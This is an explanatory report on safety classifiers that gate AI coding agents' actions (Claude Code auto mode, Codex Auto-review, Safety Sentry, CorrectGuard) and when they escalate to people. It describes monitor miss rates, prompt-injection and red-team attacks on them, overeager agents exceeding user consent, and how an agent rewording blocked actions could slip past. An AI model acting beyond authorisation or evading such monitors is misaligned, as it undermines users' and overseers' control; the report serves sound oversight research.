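| Claude Code auto mode | Allow or block | 3 blocks in a row, 20 in a session, or a fixed rule | Blocked, and the agent tries another way | 0.4% false alarms; 17% and 5.7% misses |
| Codex Auto-review | Approve or deny, with a reason | The agent asks after a denial, or repeated denials interrupt it | Denied, and the agent looks for a safer way | 9.7% and 0.7% misses |
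| Safety Sentry | Execute, ask or refuse | The output "ask" | Waits for the user's answer | 5.05% needless questions; 4.96% missing questions |
| CorrectGuard | Probability that a verdict is right | Nothing, since low scores go to a stronger model | The operator decides | 10% errors among the 24–36% of verdicts kept |

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, many of the agent's actions don't go through the classifier. Claude Code allows read-only tools, such as file search, without this check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

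The check works in two stages. In the first, a language model answers yes or no, without reasoning, to whether the action should be blocked, and is told to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' tool calls, "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and artificial attempts to send private data out.

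| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 tool calls were harmless, the first stage would flag 850 of them and the second would release 810 of those. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions, including 39 of the 982 data leaks that the first stage caught. This design resembles the earlier cascade with a stronger model, but it doesn't end with a reviewer.

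The 17% is rough because it corresponds to 9 misses in 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% can't come from a single run, where 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%, so it may be an average over several. The sample also falls into the labelling trap described earlier, because Anthropic took the 52 actions only from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

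In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Such cases are good ones to escalate because the user knows what they meant and could settle the question in seconds. But a classifier that outputs only yes or no can't identify which cases these are.

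The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. This keeps the agent from arguing for its own actions and keeps hostile text in a web page away from the classifier. But it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

Han and colleagues found that restoring missing tool results greatly reduced false rejections, whereas Anthropic found that adding tool results and explanations made its classifier worse on overeager actions. These findings are compatible because a shop's order list shows whose order the agent is cancelling, but tool results seldom show what a user meant to allow.

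### Why repeated blocks bring in a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without evading the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode therefore escalates after repeated blocks, whereas a conformal policy escalates a single action whose prediction set is ambiguous.

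Chow's rule may explain this design. The earlier examples assigned a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 0.3 to a review and 10 to a miss. But if a wrongly blocked agent needs only a few seconds to find another way, the loss from a false alarm might be 0.05. The expected loss from blocking is then at most 0.05, so blocking is better than review at every value of p. The system should accept actions with p below about 0.5% and block all others.

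After three blocks in a row, the agent is probably stuck, and another false alarm could make the user's whole task fail. If the loss from a false alarm rises back to 1, a review becomes worthwhile again for p between 3% and 70%. Counting blocks is a crude way to detect that point, but it doesn't require a calibrated probability. If false alarms were independent, they would rarely reach the limits on their own. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take 5,000 harmless actions on average.

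The weakness is that the agent gets several attempts. If each version of a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of acceptance, at least one of three versions would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version will often block the next for the same reason. But an agent that rewords the action until it passes could get through more often than that.

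Fixed rules also bring in a person, based on the kind of action and regardless of the classifier's confidence. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, a user can require a prompt for particular commands, and some tools always need the user's consent. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Users can also look through recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one. They can correct false alarms this way, but they won't find misses, because accepted actions aren't on the list.

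### Changes since the error rates appeared

The March error rates are for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so those rates may no longer apply.

Anthropic also changed the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic actions inserted into real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate on ordinary traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

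Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because of the study of 1,053 testers. According to the current documentation, the default now covers interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

The limits are still three and twenty blocks, and users can't change them. In March, Claude Code ended a run with no user present when the run reached either limit. According to Anthropic, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, unless the operator has set up another way to ask for approval.

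An unattended agent can therefore keep trying. Ending the run gave better protection against a persistent agent, but it also stopped harmless runs that had triggered several false alarms.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files but can't reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or denies it.

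Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the second agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Three questions in 10,000 actions is far fewer than the 844 escalations in the daily example, and reviewing them would take minutes and wouldn't require a team. Most of the reduction comes from the sandbox, which removes 93% of actions before any model judges them. The sandbox limits damage without needing a probability estimate, but the second agent can't catch harm that Codex does inside it.

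In tests, the second agent denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in content that the agent reads). The 99.3% covers remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside sites. Including deletion and tampering lowers it to 90.2%, which the researchers attribute mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to block. The miss rate on overeager actions was 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the comparison doesn't show which verifier is better.

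The safety check approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. If every request were safe, its false alarm rate would be 0.9%. OpenAI compared the check's verdicts with users' approvals, but people approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that an action was safe.

The two agents use different evidence from auto mode. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that reads tool results and can look up missing facts with read-only commands. For example, it could check for a backup before the log deletion. But reading tool results also exposes it to text an attacker may have written.

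After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt Codex's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer judges it again and may still deny it. The user's approval is therefore additional evidence for the reviewer, whereas under the common policy a person's decision is final.

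In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs used the same prompt-injection attacks on both products, with 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded without it. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of those. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

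### Safety Sentry

Chen and colleagues argue that a binary verdict mixes up two questions, whether an action is harmful in itself and whether the user wants it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,767 agent steps, each labelled "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Ask" is for actions that are acceptable in principle but whose purpose or target is unclear. Two language models labelled most of the steps, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

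The model gives a probability to each of the three outputs. If "refuse" has the highest probability, the system refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "execute", 30% for "ask" and 20% for "refuse". Then q is 0.625, so the system executes the action at τ = 0.5 and asks at τ = 0.68. A higher τ leads to more questions but doesn't affect refusals.

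On the test set, with a threshold of τ = 0.68, the system asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. This threshold gave the lowest sum of the two error rates, but the researchers picked it on the test set itself. They report similar results for τ = 0.65, which they chose on separate data.

The model was less accurate in new conditions. On an email service absent from the training data, it escalated needlessly in 16.5% of cases and failed to escalate when it should have in 7.7%. In another test, with the same kind of agent that had produced the training data, it failed to escalate in 14.7% of cases. The best threshold also varied by service, from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for a password manager.

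Safety Sentry's overall accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 72.7% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. Part of this gap probably comes from labelling conventions, since only Safety Sentry was trained on the researchers' examples. It was also better at using a user's stated preferences. On pairs of cases where a preference changed the right answer, its accuracy was 88.4% without the preference and 87.0% with it, whereas Claude's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

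About a third of the test cases called for a question. In ordinary traffic the share would be much lower, so more of the questions put to the user would be needless. Suppose 10,000 actions include 9,500 to execute, 400 to ask about and 100 to refuse. At the published rates, the user would get about 480 needless questions from the first group and at most 380 useful ones from the second.

Safety Sentry and a conformal policy ask for human input for different reasons. Safety Sentry learns from examples when a question is appropriate, so it can be 95% sure that it should ask. It can also give two users different decisions about the same deletion, even when it is certain in both cases. A conformal policy escalates because it can't rule out an alternative answer.

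The routing rule also ignores the probability of "refuse" unless it is the highest. Suppose the probabilities for an action are 45% for "execute", 15% for "ask" and 40% for "refuse". Then q is 0.75, and at τ = 0.68 the action runs without the system asking the user. A class-conditional threshold would keep "refuse" in the prediction set if enough calibration cases labelled "refuse" had a "refuse" probability of 40% or less. The action would then go to the user.

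An operator could also set τ by conformal calibration. Given 99 calibration cases in which the system should ask a question, τ would be the 95th-smallest q among them, and the system would execute an action only if its q were higher than τ. It would then execute the action in at most 5% of new cases of this kind on average, provided that they are exchangeable with the 99. The operator would need a separate limit for actions the system should refuse.

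### CorrectGuard

CorrectGuard is for companies that can't let staff read their users' prompts, so it can't send cases to human reviewers. A guardrail checks prompts and answers, and a second model uses the prompt and the guardrail's verdict to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. If this probability is below a cutoff, the system sets the verdict aside. Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a stronger automated evaluator.

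With only two labels, predicting whether the guardrail is right is equivalent to classifying the prompt again. If the guardrail labels a prompt "safe" and the second model assigns that verdict a 70% chance of being right, it also assigns the prompt a 30% chance of being unsafe. Only the routing is new, since the second model's estimate is used to determine when to rely on the guardrail's verdict, not to replace it.

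The researchers used 13 public datasets of harmful prompts, attacks and ordinary requests. They trained the second model on 12, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each dataset. The three guardrails did poorly, with an average accuracy of 58–69%. By keeping only the highest-scoring verdicts, the system could retain about 36% of those from one guardrail, Qwen3Guard, with 10% of the retained verdicts wrong. Allowing 20% errors raised the share retained to 60%. At the 10% error level, the best results for the other two guardrails were lower, with as few as about 24% of verdicts retained.

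A conformal rule would choose its threshold before seeing the test labels and would come with a bound on its error rate. The researchers measured the 10% error rate here on the test data, after sorting all the decisions by score. With tens of thousands of test items, chance has little effect on this figure, but the rate could be much higher on a new dataset or with a different mix of attacks.

The operator couldn't rely on the scores for a warning, because on unfamiliar datasets they differed from actual accuracy by an average of 20 points or more. The researchers advise against using them to estimate a guardrail's accuracy in production. Fixed-sequence testing could turn the scores into a bound on errors among the retained verdicts, but it needs labelled examples from the company's own traffic, which the privacy rules that motivate CorrectGuard forbid people to collect.

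### Escalating by score or by kind of action

Some companies use a score to decide which individual items to send to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides whether a change to Meta's code needs a human reviewer. A change goes to a person if it fails any of the fixed safety checks, exceeds a limit on predicted risk, or fails a review by a language model.

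Meta's default is the reverse of a coding agent's. Only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can skip human review completely, unless someone alters the setting. This caps the automation rate, while the error rate depends on how well the score ranks changes. RADAR also allows deferred review for some changes, where a person reads the code after it goes live. That saves waiting time, but it makes sense only for changes that are easy to undo.

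*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who built something close to the common policy. A small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode came out, but he still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code himself. A user at another company checks every action that touches production systems. Both decide what to review based on who or what a mistake would affect, rather than on the classifier's uncertainty.

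Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, contain a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That conclusion requires checking the blocked actions, because false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless checked actions would contain a block.

*READY or Not* (2026) tests another possible trigger for escalation. Its agents answer questions with "yes", "no" or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. Because "indeterminate" may be the correct answer, the proposed policy escalates only when a separate confidence score is low. The alternative policy sends every indeterminate verdict and all uncertain yes-or-no answers to a person.

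On this benchmark, the policy that reviews every indeterminate verdict sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review across 496 versions, compared with 53.0% for the confidence score alone. These averages don't show which policy left fewer errors. The distinction between indeterminate and uncertain verdicts still matters for a verifier, because a reviewer can't add much when the verifier is right that data are missing.

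### No documented conformal rule in production

There appears to be no public documentation of a production safety check that escalates cases based on the size of a conformal prediction set. The closest examples are designs and tests. Singh and colleagues outline a system that would send cases with ambiguous or empty sets to a review queue and log every decision for recalibration. The published results for ConformalGuard, which sends emails to analysts according to conformal p-values, come from a test on labelled emails.

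*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) applies the common policy to held-out medical cases, but flags cases instead of rejecting them. It also counts flagged cases as human work because a clinician has to look at them. If the daily example counted its 326 rejections the same way, it would need 1,170 reviews instead of 844. With a coding agent, rejections don't add human reviews because the agent itself deals with a rejected action.

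The lack of documentation is only weak evidence that nobody uses conformal prediction sets to decide when to escalate. Companies have reason to keep their thresholds secret, since an attacker could exploit them. A company with a binary verifier could also calibrate its two cutoffs conformally and describe them only as "risk thresholds".

A company might also have practical reasons not to use conformal prediction. A classifier that outputs only yes or no gives no score to calibrate, though an operator with access to the model could use the probability of "yes". Real unsafe examples are scarce. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test would be enough for a limit of 5% on the average miss rate, but not for 1%. And because people had already noticed all 52, they aren't exchangeable with the dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

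### When the law requires a person

European law requires human involvement in some moderation decisions, regardless of a verifier's confidence. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to complain about moderation decisions, including decisions to leave up content they reported. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't rely on automated means alone. The Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024, but most small companies are exempt from this duty.

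Here, an objection from the person affected triggers human review. A platform could automatically remove a post whose prediction set is {unsafe} and still need a human reviewer if the author complains. It therefore has to staff for complaints about confident decisions as well as for ambiguous cases, and a smaller α doesn't necessarily reduce those complaints.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard an output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a match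 before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
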